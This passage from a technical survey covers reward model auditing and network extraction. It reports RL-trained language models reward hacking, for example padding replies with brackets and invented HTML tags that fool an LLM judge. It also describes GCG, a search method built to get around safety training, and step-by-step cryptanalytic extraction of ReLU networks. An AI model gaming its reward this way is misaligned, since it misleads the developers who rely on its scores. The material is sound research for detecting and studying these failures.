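Using 32 random perturbations also limits what the sharpness estimate can detect. In a space with a billion dimensions, a random direction has almost no overlap with any particular direction (typically about 0.00003 on a scale from 0 to 1). The estimate therefore reflects average steepness and can miss a single very steep direction. *Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) instead defines sharpness as the largest increase in loss within a given radius and approximates it with a step along the gradient. It aims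 to keep a model's correct answers diverse rather than to prevent reward hacking.

Kim and colleagues also note that such methods are sensitive to the scale of the parameters. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights and constants by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every output unchanged, but it can change the measured sharpness. A sharpness score is therefore more useful for comparing stages of one training run than for comparing different models.

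### Hacking a judge

Ackermann and colleagues trained two Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a collection of school-level math word problems, rewarding them for correct answers and proper formatting. In some runs, a rule checked the answer exactly. In others, a small language model read the problem, the correct answer and the reply, then scored the reply's correctness from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of test problems each model solved after training.

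| Source of correctness score | Model size | Before training | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check | 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Exact check | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Language-model judge | 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Language-model judge | 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

When trained on a judge's scores without regularization, the larger model lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems. Models learned to fill their replies with brackets and invented HTML tags, which the judge scored highly. In a run with the smaller model, the gradient norm rose as this reward hacking began.

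The comparison with the KL penalty is less certain, because the figures for the 1.5B model come from single runs and the researchers did not tune either penalty's strength for these tasks. They did tune both on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, where a 3B model beat the reference replies 59% of the time with gradient regularization, 53% with a KL penalty and 44% with neither. They repeated the whole process three times with a 1.5B model, and gradient regularization beat the KL penalty each time. Reference resets did slightly better than both in the repeat with the most accurate reward model.

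### When the true reward jumps

Changing a GSM8K answer from 17 to 18, like inserting the word "not", barely changes the text but can make a correct reply wrong. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a correct-answer reward may be truly discontinuous. A perfectly accurate proxy would then have sharp pairs too, and Proposition 3.4 would not show that anything was wrong.

One proposal is to measure distance by meaning, using the numbers that represent a text inside a language model. But this distance has to separate replies that differ in ways that matter to people, and identifying those differences was much of the purpose of the true reward.

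Gradient regularization also helped when a rule checked answers exactly, and the theory does not fully explain why. Ackermann and colleagues found that unregularized models focused too much on the easier rewards for formatting. On MATH, a harder set of problems, an unregularized model's accuracy fell from 15.2% at step 250 to 14.3% at step 1,000 in categories where it had initially solved less than 20% of the problems. With gradient regularization, accuracy rose from 15.4% to 16.2%. The check was exact for both easy and hard questions, so a sharp error in the proxy is unlikely to have caused the decline.

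### Checking the sign of each update

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) consider how much the reward model would have to change before a reply's advantage changed sign. The sign determines whether training makes the reply more or less likely. This approach doesn't require a distance between texts.

Let h be the list of numbers that summarizes the prompt and reply, from which the reward model's last layer computes the score w·h + b. If only w can change, the smallest change that reverses the sign of an advantage A has size

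Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖,

where h̄ is the average of h over the group of replies. The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. Suppose that ε = 0.02 and that two replies both lie at a distance of 10 from the group's average. A reply with an advantage of 0.5 has Δ = 0.05 and gets a weight of 0.6. A reply with an advantage of 0.1 has Δ = 0.01 and gets a weight of −1, so training pushes it in the opposite direction. In the experiments with Pythia 1B, the researchers set ε so that about 40% of replies in each batch got a negative weight.

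The method had the highest win rate in five of six comparisons with other approaches. For Pythia 1B on the summarization task, it raised the win rate from 21% to 60%. The proxy's accuracy on the policy's replies stayed around 60%, while in ordinary training it dropped towards 50%, which is chance level. The method still needed a KL penalty, because when that penalty was very weak, the true reward collapsed with or without the method.

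Δ covers only changes to the last layer, but it also predicted which signs would survive other changes. Its rank correlation with sign stability was 0.72 when the researchers perturbed the whole reward model and 0.67 when they added noise to the numerical representation of the input text.

A large Δ does not mean that the sign is correct. Because A equals w·(h − h̄), the formula simplifies to Δ = ‖w‖·|cos θ|, where θ is the angle between w and the reply's deviation from the group. A hack that moves h straight along w gets the largest possible Δ, however bad the reply is. Δ shows whether slightly different reward models would produce the same sign, but they may all be wrong in the same way. Ono and colleagues cite a similar finding for groups of separately trained reward models, which fail together when they all reward the same irrelevant feature.

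### Smoothing the score along a reply

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Standard training of a reward model uses only its output after the last token, so halfway through two replies, its outputs often identify the better reply no more reliably than a coin toss. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) adds two penalties to the Bradley–Terry loss. One is the squared change in score between adjacent tokens, and the other is the squared gap between each intermediate score and the final one. Together they push each intermediate score towards the expected final score, given the text so far.

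For Llama 3.1 8B, the average squared change in score between adjacent tokens fell from 9.18 to 0.06. The smoother score was much more accurate halfway through the replies, at 85% compared with 51%, but about as accurate at the end, at 92.5% compared with 92.6%.

Some abrupt changes are also useful. When a reply listing Fibonacci numbers contained 10 instead of 8, the new model's score dropped sharply at the mistake and then partly recovered. Too much smoothing can lower accuracy on complete replies, which fell to 87% in tests with the adjacent-token penalty alone when its weight was raised to 10.

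These penalties compare a partial reply with its own continuation. Ackermann and colleagues' sharp pairs are two separate actions, which for a language model would be two complete replies. A reward model could therefore still give one bad reply a very high score, as long as the score rose gradually over the course of the reply. Nikulkov did not test whether the method prevents reward hacking. In reinforcement learning, the method matched a standard setup in quality, and one version used 27% less peak memory because a single model both scored replies and predicted the scores of unfinished ones.

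### Flat but wrong regions

Ackermann and colleagues warn that gradient regularization could favour flat but incorrect regions of the proxy reward and might even cause reward hacking there. The gradient norm would then be misleading. They saw no such case in their experiments and know of no proxy rewards with this property.

A reward model can have an exploitable flaw without having sharp peaks. Suppose that a reward model adds 0.01 for each word up to a limit of 1,000 words and ignores the content. The score never changes sharply from one word to the next, and it is flat beyond the limit, but it rewards padding. Wahi uses excessive length as an example of a flaw that many kinds of optimization can exploit.

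Flatness can also have little to do with accuracy. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that the policy gradient becomes small whenever the reward model gives similar scores to the replies that the language model is likely to write. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), where V is the average variance of those scores. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. They also show that a perfectly accurate reward model can lead to much slower progress than one that is wrong about almost every comparison.

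A completed hack also produces similar scores. Suppose a model chooses between an ordinary reply with a score of 0 and a reply full of brackets with a score of 1. A single parameter t determines the probability p = σ(t) of the second reply. The expected reward is p, and its slope with respect to t is p(1 − p).

| Probability of the bracketed reply | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
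| Gradient norm | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The gradient norm rises as the hack spreads, then returns to its initial level once the hack dominates the model's replies. The table would be identical if the second reply were a real improvement instead of a hack, so the rise shows only that the model's behaviour is changing quickly. The spikes after reference resets are consistent with this, since they came while the reward was rising fast.

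### The gradient norm as a warning

A practitioners' guide, *What Broke & Why* (2026), recommends watching for sudden increases in the gradient norm and in drift from the starting model. According to the guide, most failed training runs show warning signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks down. The guide also recommends watching the spread of scores within each group of replies. When every reply in a group gets the same score, all the group's advantages are zero, and so is its policy gradient. A falling spread can therefore give a warning when the gradient norm is low.

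The size of a gradient may reveal very little about an individual answer. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems whose ID numbers secretly contained the answers. They computed a different gradient, which shows how the parameters would have to change to make a given answer more likely. Early in training, its norm averaged 0.23 for answers that exploited the leak and 0.24 for honest ones.

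The direction of the gradient was more useful. Wang and colleagues sorted the answers into two clusters by direction, and a strong language model inspected 16 examples from each to identify the cluster of hacks. The method's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.77 early in training but fell to 0.16 by step 20. More than 90% of the answers were hacks by then, and the method could no longer separate out the few honest ones.

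Developers can use a high sharpness reading as a warning that small changes in the policy are having large effects on the proxy reward. The reading proves an error in the proxy only if they can justify a limit on how steeply the true reward changes. Repeating the measurement during training is more likely to catch a narrow peak than random testing, because optimization tends to move the policy towards such peaks. But a low reading is consistent with an accurate reward, a smooth bias or a completed reward hack, and gives no information about peaks the policy has not yet approached.

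Telling these cases apart requires evidence from outside the proxy. In the GSM8K experiments, the judge's scores kept rising during the hacking, and the researchers found the collapse by checking the model's answers against known solutions.

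## Scoring every one-token answer to a question

The gradient norm describes a reward model only near the replies that a policy currently writes. If the set of possible replies is small enough, an auditor can score all of them instead. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) did this for ten openly available reward models, scoring every one-token answer.

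### The procedure

Christian and colleagues chose the ten models from the leaderboard of RewardBench, a benchmark of sampled comparisons. Each test item pairs a better and a worse reply to a prompt, and a model's accuracy is the share of items in which it scores the better reply higher. Nine of the models ranked in the top twenty, and the tenth was the highest-ranked model with two billion parameters. Four of the ten are based on Google's Gemma 2 language models and six on Meta's Llama 3 family.

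The researchers used the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded each model's score for every token in its vocabulary as a one-token answer. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma about 256,000, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of code. Each token requires a separate run, so one question takes about 1.8 million runs across the ten models.

The top entry in the finished list is certain to be the model's highest-scoring one-token answer to that question, however irregular the function is, so the method needs no Lipschitz constant. By contrast, a random sample of 1,000 tokens from the Llama vocabulary has only a 16% chance of including any of the 22 highest-scoring ones.

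### Models that disagree

The same developer trained two of the models, GRM-Gemma2-2B and GRM-Llama3.2-3B, on the same comparisons. The Gemma model gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope". The Llama model scored "freedom" highest, with "opportunity" and "discovery" also near the top. The Gemma model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violent crimes, while the Llama model's lowest-scoring answers were mostly fragments of code.

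Capital letters also changed the scores. The Llama model scored "LOVE" at 3.25 and "love" at 2.28. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap implies a 72% chance that an annotator would prefer the capitalized version.

To compare the models with people, Christian and colleagues scored a second list of about 7,500 things, people and concepts from EloEverything, a website where 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of items. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ between two models was 0.55, which means they ordered a random pair of items the same way about 78% of the time. Between a model and the website's users, it was 0.29, or about 65% of pairs. The users are not a representative sample and also saw pictures, which may explain some of the gap between people and models, but not the models' disagreement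 with one another.

RewardBench accuracy could not have shown that one model ranks "love" first and another ranks "freedom" first, because the question has no single correct answer. Leaderboard ranks did give some information about disagreement, since models with close ranks tended to order tokens similarly.

Researchers can learn more from sampled replies by comparing the models' scores with one another. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models and found that they were similarly accurate on familiar data but diverged on unfamiliar data. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models trained independently on the same data. The variance of their scores for the same reply averaged more than 4. That figure may overstate the disagreement, because the Bradley–Terry formula allows a different constant to be added to all of each model's scores. Kendall's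 τ avoids this problem by using only the order of the scores.

### The influence of the base model

In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the disagreement comes from the base model, the language model from which a developer builds a reward model. They tested the same ten models with 54 questions about the best or worst thing. Scoring every token for each question would have taken almost 100 million runs, so they scored 263 words from psychologists' lists for "agency" (individual goals, as in "freedom" and "success") and "communion" (relationships, as in "love" and "family"). On the positive questions, the Llama models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma models did.

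The ten models differ in other ways too, so the researchers trained new reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same data and settings. They scored every token in the vocabulary after every 1,000 training steps. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models narrowed early in training but never closed. In runs that varied the amount of data, closing the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. A reward model built from Qwen 2.5 3B still differed from both after that much training.

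The gap was already present in the language models themselves. If two language models give an answer probabilities p and q, then log q − log p acts as a reward that would turn the first model into the second. The raw difference can be very large for junk tokens that neither model would write, so the researchers used

½(p + q) · (log q − log p).

They calculated this score for the 85,517 tokens that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B share. In the direction from Gemma to Llama, "Freedom" had the highest score of any word and "Love" had the lowest.

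Sampled comparisons can also detect a base model's influence on a reward model. *RewardBench 2* (2025), the benchmark's successor, reports that reward models rank replies from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do. The effect remained after the researchers separated the models by training data.

Neither token-scoring study trained a policy on the ten reward models, so it is unclear how strongly a preference for "love" or "freedom" would show up in a chatbot's replies.

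### "Best" and "worst"

Christian and colleagues also compared the scores from their 2025 study with a list that rates the emotional tone of words from −5 to 5. For the "greatest thing" question, scores rose with tone, and in eight of the ten models they rose more steeply among positive words than among negative ones. RewardBench accuracy would not show this difference, because it depends only on which reply scores higher, not by how much.

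The researchers worry that such models are not sensitive enough to differences among harmful answers. They suggest this may be because annotators are usually asked which reply is better, rather than which is worse. The weakness may not matter much when good replies are available, because training then moves the policy away from all the bad ones. It matters more when every reply the policy is likely to write is poor.

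Replacing "greatest" with "best" barely changed the scores. With "worst", negative words received the high scores, and on average the finer distinctions were now among negative words, although only five of the ten models showed this clearly. The scores for "worst" did not simply reverse those for "best", because many tokens, such as code fragments, scored low on both questions, and a few, such as "Depends" and "Impossible", scored high on both.

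An ordinary benchmark does not test the same answers under opposite questions, so it would also have missed this. A targeted test on a small sample could have found it. *RMGAP* (2026), for example, tests reward models on prompts that ask for different styles of reply, with two paraphrases of each prompt. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, one of the ten models in the 2025 study, averaged 67% on it.

Language models used as judges can be sensitive even to harmless rewording. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a judge ranked four models on question answering under five wordings of its instructions, and the average τ between the rankings was only 0.18. Some of the sensitivity in reward models may come from the people whose choices they learn from. In a small survey reported in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), about 13% of participants changed a rating by at least 15 points on a 100-point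 scale when a prompt was reworded but kept its meaning.

### Common words and identity groups

More common English words tended to get higher scores. The effect was significant in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Positive words are also more common, so Christian and colleagues repeated the analysis while controlling for tone. The number of models with a significant effect fell to two for "best" and five for "greatest" but rose to eight for "worst". Tone therefore seems to explain much of the effect for the positive questions. The researchers suspect the rest comes from the base model, which learned to predict common words. Benchmark accuracy would not separate this bias from the many other differences between two full-length replies.

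Several models also gave very low scores to the names of identity groups. GRM-Llama3.2-3B gave "homosexuals" the second-lowest score in its vocabulary as an answer to the "greatest thing" question. These words often scored low on the "worst thing" question too, where a low score is desirable. When the researchers added each token's scores on the two questions, 14 of GRM-Gemma2-2B's 20 lowest totals belonged to words for ethnic, national, religious or sexual groups, and "Jews" had the lowest. The 14 also included "Germans" and "Whites", so the model may give low scores to any short answer that names such a group.

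The comparison with EloEverything supports the same conclusion. Its users ranked "Black people" about 200th out of 7,500 items, while the term's average rank across the models was 6,591.

Christian and colleagues think these groups appear too often in the rejected replies of the training data, but they did not test this. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) demonstrates a suitable method on other features of replies. It compares how strongly a feature is associated with annotators' choices and with the reward model's choices.

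Scoring the whole vocabulary revealed the low scores without anyone having to suspect a problem first. A benchmark would have revealed them only if its designers had included these words in otherwise similar replies.

### Longer answers

A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows 128,000^n answers that are n tokens long. The times below are calculated for a computer that scores 1,000 answers per second.

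| Length in tokens | Possible answers | Time to score them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128,000 | 2 minutes |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^10 | 190 days |
| 3 | 2.1 × 10^15 | 66,000 years |
| 10 | 1.2 × 10^51 | 4 × 10^40 years |

A thousand such computers could score every two-token answer in under five hours, but scoring all three-token answers would take them 66 years. Enumeration has to score each input separately, unlike a proof that covers a continuous range of inputs at once.

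For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a search method that other researchers had developed to find text that gets around a language model's safety training. It starts with a string of tokens, uses the model's slopes to propose replacements that might improve the score, and repeats the process with the new string. The method only swaps tokens, so the answer stays the same length.

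The researchers applied this search to GRM-Gemma2-2B. "LOVE" had scored 4.56 as a one-token answer to the "greatest thing" question, one of the highest scores in the vocabulary. The search found that "LIFE" with two asterisks before it and a full stop after it scored 9.45. A complete list of one-token scores is therefore a poor guide to how high slightly longer answers can score.

Searches over still longer answers found many ungrammatical strings with high scores. Some patterns from the one-token lists also reappeared. Code fragments scored low on both "best" and "worst", and answers that called the question subjective scored high on both.

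Unlike enumeration, the search cannot prove that it has found the highest-scoring answer, because it tries only a tiny fraction of the possible strings and because slopes imperfectly predict a swap's effect. It may also get stuck at an answer that no single swap improves, even if changing two tokens together would.

Some flaws cannot appear in one-token answers. For example, a reward model's bias towards long replies cannot be detected when every answer has the same length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that length, sycophancy and overconfidence still biased the scores of five high-quality reward models.

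Studying such flaws requires samples of longer replies. *RewardExplainer* (2026) analyzed 50 pairs of replies and identified six possible ways to exploit a reward model, including needless elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Further training aimed at these weaknesses improved three reward models' results on two tests of bias and reward hacking.

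## Linear pieces in robot policies, and recovering a network from its kinks

An auditor can list every token in a vocabulary but not every input to a robot's policy, because joint angles and speeds vary continuously. But if the policy is a ReLU network, it has finitely many linear regions, and a single linear formula gives the action in each. For a robot with n sensor readings, n + 1 well-chosen queries inside a region are enough to determine the policy throughout that region. Those queries don't determine the policy in the next region, so it matters how often the robot crosses into a new one and how much the policy's slope changes when it does.

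### Counting regions along a robot's path

In 2022, Cohan and colleagues counted these crossings for policies that controlled four simulated bodies: HalfCheetah, Walker, Ant and Swimmer. They trained the policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning method that limits how far each update can change the policy. They used 18 network shapes, with one to four layers and 32 to 192 units in total, and ran each experiment with five random seeds.

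The researchers identified each region by its activation pattern, the list of which units are on and off. A simulation produces one state per time step, so they joined successive states with straight segments and counted every region boundary those segments crossed.

The count is exact because the points where units switch can be calculated directly. Points on the segment from state s₀ to state s₁ have the form (1 − u)s₀ + u·s₁, for u from 0 to 1. A first-layer unit's weighted sum z is linear in u, so it crosses zero at most once. If z is −1 at the start and 3 at the end, the unit switches at u = 0.25. The switching points of all the first-layer units divide the segment into pieces. On each piece, the inputs to the second layer are also linear in u, so the same calculation finds that layer's switching points, and so on through the network. Sampling points along the segment instead could miss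 a short region.

Training only modestly shrank the regions where the robot spends its time, even though smaller regions would allow finer control. Along the path of the finished HalfCheetah policy, the number of crossings rose by about 50% over two million training steps. Paths of random actions had a similar density of crossings. Along the path the policy followed at each stage of training, the number of crossings rose quickly from near zero, but the path also grew longer, and the density fell.

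Cohan and colleagues saw a similar gradual rise on LunarLander, a landing task without repetitive movements. Networks trained to copy a finished policy had far fewer crossings and showed no general rise. The researchers suspect that a network's initial weights and the order in which it encounters states affect how its regions develop.

All these counts are far below the theoretical maximum, which grows exponentially with the number of layers. Two units can fold the interval from 0 to 1 in half by computing

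2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½),

which rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. Another layer of two units can fold each of those pieces again. Ten such layers, with only 20 units between them, produce 1,024 pieces. Four layers of 16 units could divide a line into as many as 17⁴ = 83,521 pieces. On long straight lines through the input space, Cohan and colleagues found about one crossing per unit, or roughly 64 for a network of that size, and training barely changed the number.

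The whole input space contains many more regions than any one line crosses. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) notes that the maximum number of regions also grows exponentially with the number of inputs, which makes proofs that check regions one by one computationally demanding.

### Counting kinks without measuring them

Counting linear regions gives every kink the same weight, however slight, but researchers have often used these counts to measure what a network can express. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) mentions a ReLU variant designed to create more regions.

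Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, point out that neighbouring regions can have almost the same linear function. Instead of counting regions, they measure the area between a function and the straight line joining its values at two inputs. Between x = 2 and x = 4, the first section's spiked reward has three kinks and an area of 0.1. Over the same distance, that section's fine sawtooth has 1,999 kinks and an area of 0.001.

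The two measures also diverged in real networks. Gamba and colleagues trained image classifiers of increasing width on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 20% of the training labels corrupted. The density of regions grew steadily with width, while the area rose and then fell, roughly in step with the error rate on new images. The widest networks therefore had the most regions but were closer to straight lines than some narrower ones.

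According to *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, a later study, from 2023, found relatively simple regions near the data. These measurements concern networks in general rather than robot policies. Cohan and colleagues reported the average density of crossings, not the change in slope at each one, so their results cannot rule out a single severe kink on a path with few crossings. An auditor with the policy's weights could check for such a kink by computing the slope on both sides of every crossing.

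### What one kink reveals

Kinks can also help an auditor who has only black-box access. Suppose that the auditor knows a function has two inputs and one hidden unit, but doesn't know the numbers in it:

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 + 2·max(0, 3x₁ − x₂ − 2).

The auditor first keeps x₂ at 0 and varies x₁. Two queries near x₁ = 0 give a value of 1 and a slope of 0. Two queries near x₁ = 2 give a slope of 6 and a value of 9 at x₁ = 2. The corresponding lines, 1 and 6x₁ − 3, meet at x₁ = 2/3. A fifth query there returns 1, as it should if the two lines meet at a single kink.

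Three queries close to the kink on each side then give the slopes in x₁ and x₂, which are (0, 0) on one side and (6, −2) on the other. The difference is (6, −2), so the unit's weights are in the ratio 3 to −1. Because the kink lies at (2/3, 0), the unit must switch between off and on along the line 3x₁ − x₂ = 2, and it is on where the slope is not zero. In total, eleven queries determine the function at every input.

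The auditor cannot recover the scale of the weights, but this does not affect the audit, because rescaling one layer and adjusting the next to match leaves every output unchanged.

The method also works when other units are present, as long as only one unit switches at the kink. The others contribute equally to the slopes on both sides, so their contributions cancel in the difference. However, the auditor can no longer tell on which side the unit is active. Since max(0, z) = z + max(0, −z), a unit that turns on as z becomes positive bends the function exactly as much as one that turns off there, and the other units could supply the term z by which the two differ.

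Knowing the form of the function plays the same role here as a known Lipschitz constant did in the first section. If an auditor knows that the spiked reward comes from one layer of five units and has found kinks only at 0 and 1, three units are unaccounted for, so the auditor would know to keep searching. Finding the remaining kinks would reveal the spike. The auditor could still miss them by checking only x = 2 and x = 4, because the reward has the same value and a slope of 0 at both points, just as it would if there were no kinks between them.

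### Recovering a network layer by layer

Most of the research on this problem comes from cryptographers, who study it as a way of stealing a model. Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Ilya Mironov published the basic method in 2020. They recovered a network with about 100,000 parameters, nearly all of them in a single layer of 128 units, from about three million queries. The method has five steps:

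1. Search along lines between random inputs until the kinks on them are located.
2. Compare the slopes on the two sides of each kink to get the ratios of a unit's weights.
3. Pick out the first-layer units. A first-layer unit switches on a flat surface, so all its kinks give the same ratios. The surface for a deeper unit bends wherever an earlier unit switches, so its ratios vary from place to place.
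4. Work out on which side of its surface each unit is on.
5. Use the recovered layer to calculate the inputs to the next layer, then repeat the process there.

Deeper layers are harder to recover because the attacker can't set their inputs freely. These inputs are outputs of earlier ReLU units, so they are never negative, and often about half of them are zero. From one kink, the attacker can recover only the weights attached to units that are on at that point, so they have to combine several kinks to get the full set.

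The fourth step was the main obstacle to attacking larger networks. Trying every combination of signs for a layer of 256 units would take 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, found a much faster method. Starting at a kink, they change the input slightly in the direction that affects the target unit most, and then in the opposite direction. The unit passes the change to later layers only if it turns on, so the direction that changes the output more is probably the one that turns it on. Other units can reverse this comparison at some kinks, so the method takes a majority vote over 200 of them.

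They tested it on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.25 million parameters. The attack found the signs of all 2,048 hidden units in about half an hour on a 256-core computer. But the researchers assumed the attacker already knew every unit's weight ratios, so they did not recover the whole network from queries alone.

Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, explain why that assumption matters. Earlier methods for finding the ratios had rarely worked beyond the third layer, because the kinks sometimes provided too few independent equations and the methods sometimes assigned a deeper unit's kinks to the layer under attack. After correcting both problems, the researchers recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers of eight units from queries alone. The copy's relative error was at most 0.036%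 on 73% of the input space. That may be accurate enough for someone stealing a network, but a claim about its behavior on all inputs would also have to cover the other 27%.

The flat half of the ReLU seems to cause some of the difficulty. A leaky ReLU outputs a small fraction of a negative z instead of zero, so it never blocks a signal completely. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) compared the two types in synthetic networks. In the deepest hidden layer of the largest network, the attack recovered 51 to 57 units with leaky ReLUs and none with ordinary ones. The attacker had access to the network's internal activity and parameters, so these tests show only the relative difficulty of the two types.

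All the methods also require the attacker to choose the inputs. Blum and Rivest showed in 1993 that the problem is much harder with a fixed set of examples, where even deciding whether some network of three threshold units fits them is NP-complete. An auditor who has only logs of a robot's past behaviour would face this harder problem.

### When the answer is only a label

Many classifiers report only the winning class. The slopes of their scores are then invisible, but the boundary between two classes still bends where a hidden unit switches. Suppose that a classifier answers "dog" when x₂ is greater than 1 + 2·max(0, x₁ − 1), and "cat" otherwise. By repeatedly halving the gap between a "dog" input and a "cat" input, an auditor finds these points on the boundary:

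| x₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ at the boundary | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The first two points lie on a flat line and the last two on a line with slope 2. The lines meet at (1, 1), so the hidden unit switches there. One bend is not enough to find the unit's weights, because the labels don't show how quickly the lead "dog" has over "cat" changes on either side. In two dimensions, a second bend from the same unit would give a second point on its switching line, and the two points would determine the ratio of the weights.

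*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into an attack on deep networks. The attack follows a boundary until it bends, collects many of these bends and then recovers the network layer by layer. To find the side of a bend on which a unit is active, it follows the boundary from the bend in both directions and measures how far it gets before a unit in a later layer switches. The distance is usually shorter on the side where the target unit is active.

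The researchers reported recovering all 935,370 parameters of a CIFAR-10 network with 832 hidden units, but their software used the network's internal states to detect switches and calculate the boundary's direction. The experiment therefore tested the attack's mathematics, but not whether an outsider could carry it out with labels alone.

### Units that almost never switch

In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) found a gap in the claim that the number of queries the label-only attack needs grows only polynomially with the size of the network. The attack needs at least two bends from every unit, but some units are on for almost every input and others are almost always off.

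They trained networks with 20 layers and 256 units per hidden layer on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing). In each layer, they measured how often the unit least often on was on, and how often the unit least often off was off. Both probabilities fell roughly exponentially with depth. Across a million bends, how often the attack found one of a unit's bends was closely proportional to how often that unit switched. If the rarest switching probability fell by a factor of three per layer, for example, finding such a unit ten layers deeper would take about 59,000 times as many queries.

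A unit that is always on does not create a kink, but it still passes information to the next layer. Ito and colleagues removed one such unit from the ninth layer of their reconstruction and then tried to recover the tenth. More kinks reduced the error in the recovered weights at first, but the improvement levelled off. The error was smaller in wider networks.

An always-on unit is a linear function of its inputs, so its weights combine with the next layer's and affect the kinks there. Their remedy is for the attacker to recover this combined effect from those kinks, without seeing the unit switch. The resulting copy matches the original as long as the unit stays on.

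Units that are almost always off could be the most important ones for an auditor, although Ito and colleagues consider them less of a problem because their output is usually zero. Suppose that a deep unit turns on for one input in a million and adds 10 to the score of a dangerous action. In 100,000 random queries, there is a 90% chance that the unit never turns on. A copy of the network without this unit would still match the original on 999,999 of every million inputs. An auditor who knew the network's shape would know that a unit was missing, but not whether it was harmless.

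### A complete recovery from labels

In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (September 2026), Ito, Miura and Todo carried out the whole label-only attack on trained deep networks without looking inside them. They developed a new way to find the side of a bend on which a unit is active. When a unit becomes active, it adds a component in line with its own weights to the direction of the class boundary. Over many bends, the boundary's direction therefore lines up more strongly with those weights, positively or negatively, on the active side.

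This test reuses bends that the attack has already collected. On a network with five layers of 128 units, it correctly identified 506 of 510 signs from 50 bends per unit. The earlier method got 337 right from the same bends, even with access to the network's internal states.

The complete attacks used smaller networks, with 16 units in each hidden layer:

| Training data | Hidden layers | Hidden units recovered | Queries | Same label as the original |
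|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 64 of 64 | 5.3 billion | 98.5% |
| MNIST | 6 | 93 of 96 | 106 billion | 99.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 64 of 64 | 5.3 billion | 100.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 95 of 96 | 106 billion | 99.7% |

The four missing units were on for at most 1% of random inputs. They cannot explain the lowest score, because the attack recovered every hidden unit of the network with that score. Small numerical errors are a more likely cause. The researchers measured agreement on 100,000 random-noise inputs, so the percentages do not directly show how well the copies would classify real images.

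Biswas and colleagues caution that agreement between predictions does not prove that two networks have the same parameters. Ito and colleagues had better evidence because they also compared the recovered hidden-layer weights with the originals and found them nearly identical. An auditor could not make that comparison without already having the original weights.

The attack needed many queries for networks of this size. It used roughly 7.5 million on each network with six hidden layers, which has about 14,000 parameters, and nearly all of those queries went to collecting bends.

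### From small networks to language models

The policies in Cohan and colleagues' experiments are about as large as the networks that Liu and colleagues recovered. They also output numbers rather than labels, which makes recovery easier. An auditor would need to know the network's shape, feed it arbitrary sensor readings and read its average action before PPO adds random noise for exploration. This is possible in a simulator but much harder with a physical robot. Liu and colleagues also assume 64-bit arithmetic, while the software that Cohan and colleagues used normally uses 32-bit arithmetic.

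Language models are much further from meeting these conditions. Many use smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs, and self-attention multiplies numbers that both depend on the input, so the model is not piecewise linear. Canales-Martínez and colleagues say that their attack cannot handle smooth functions, which have no kinks to find. Smooth networks can still be recoverable in principle. Charles Fefferman proved in 1994 that the complete input-output behaviour of a network with one common type of smooth unit determines its weights, apart from harmless changes such as reordering units, but his proof did not provide a practical way to find the weights.

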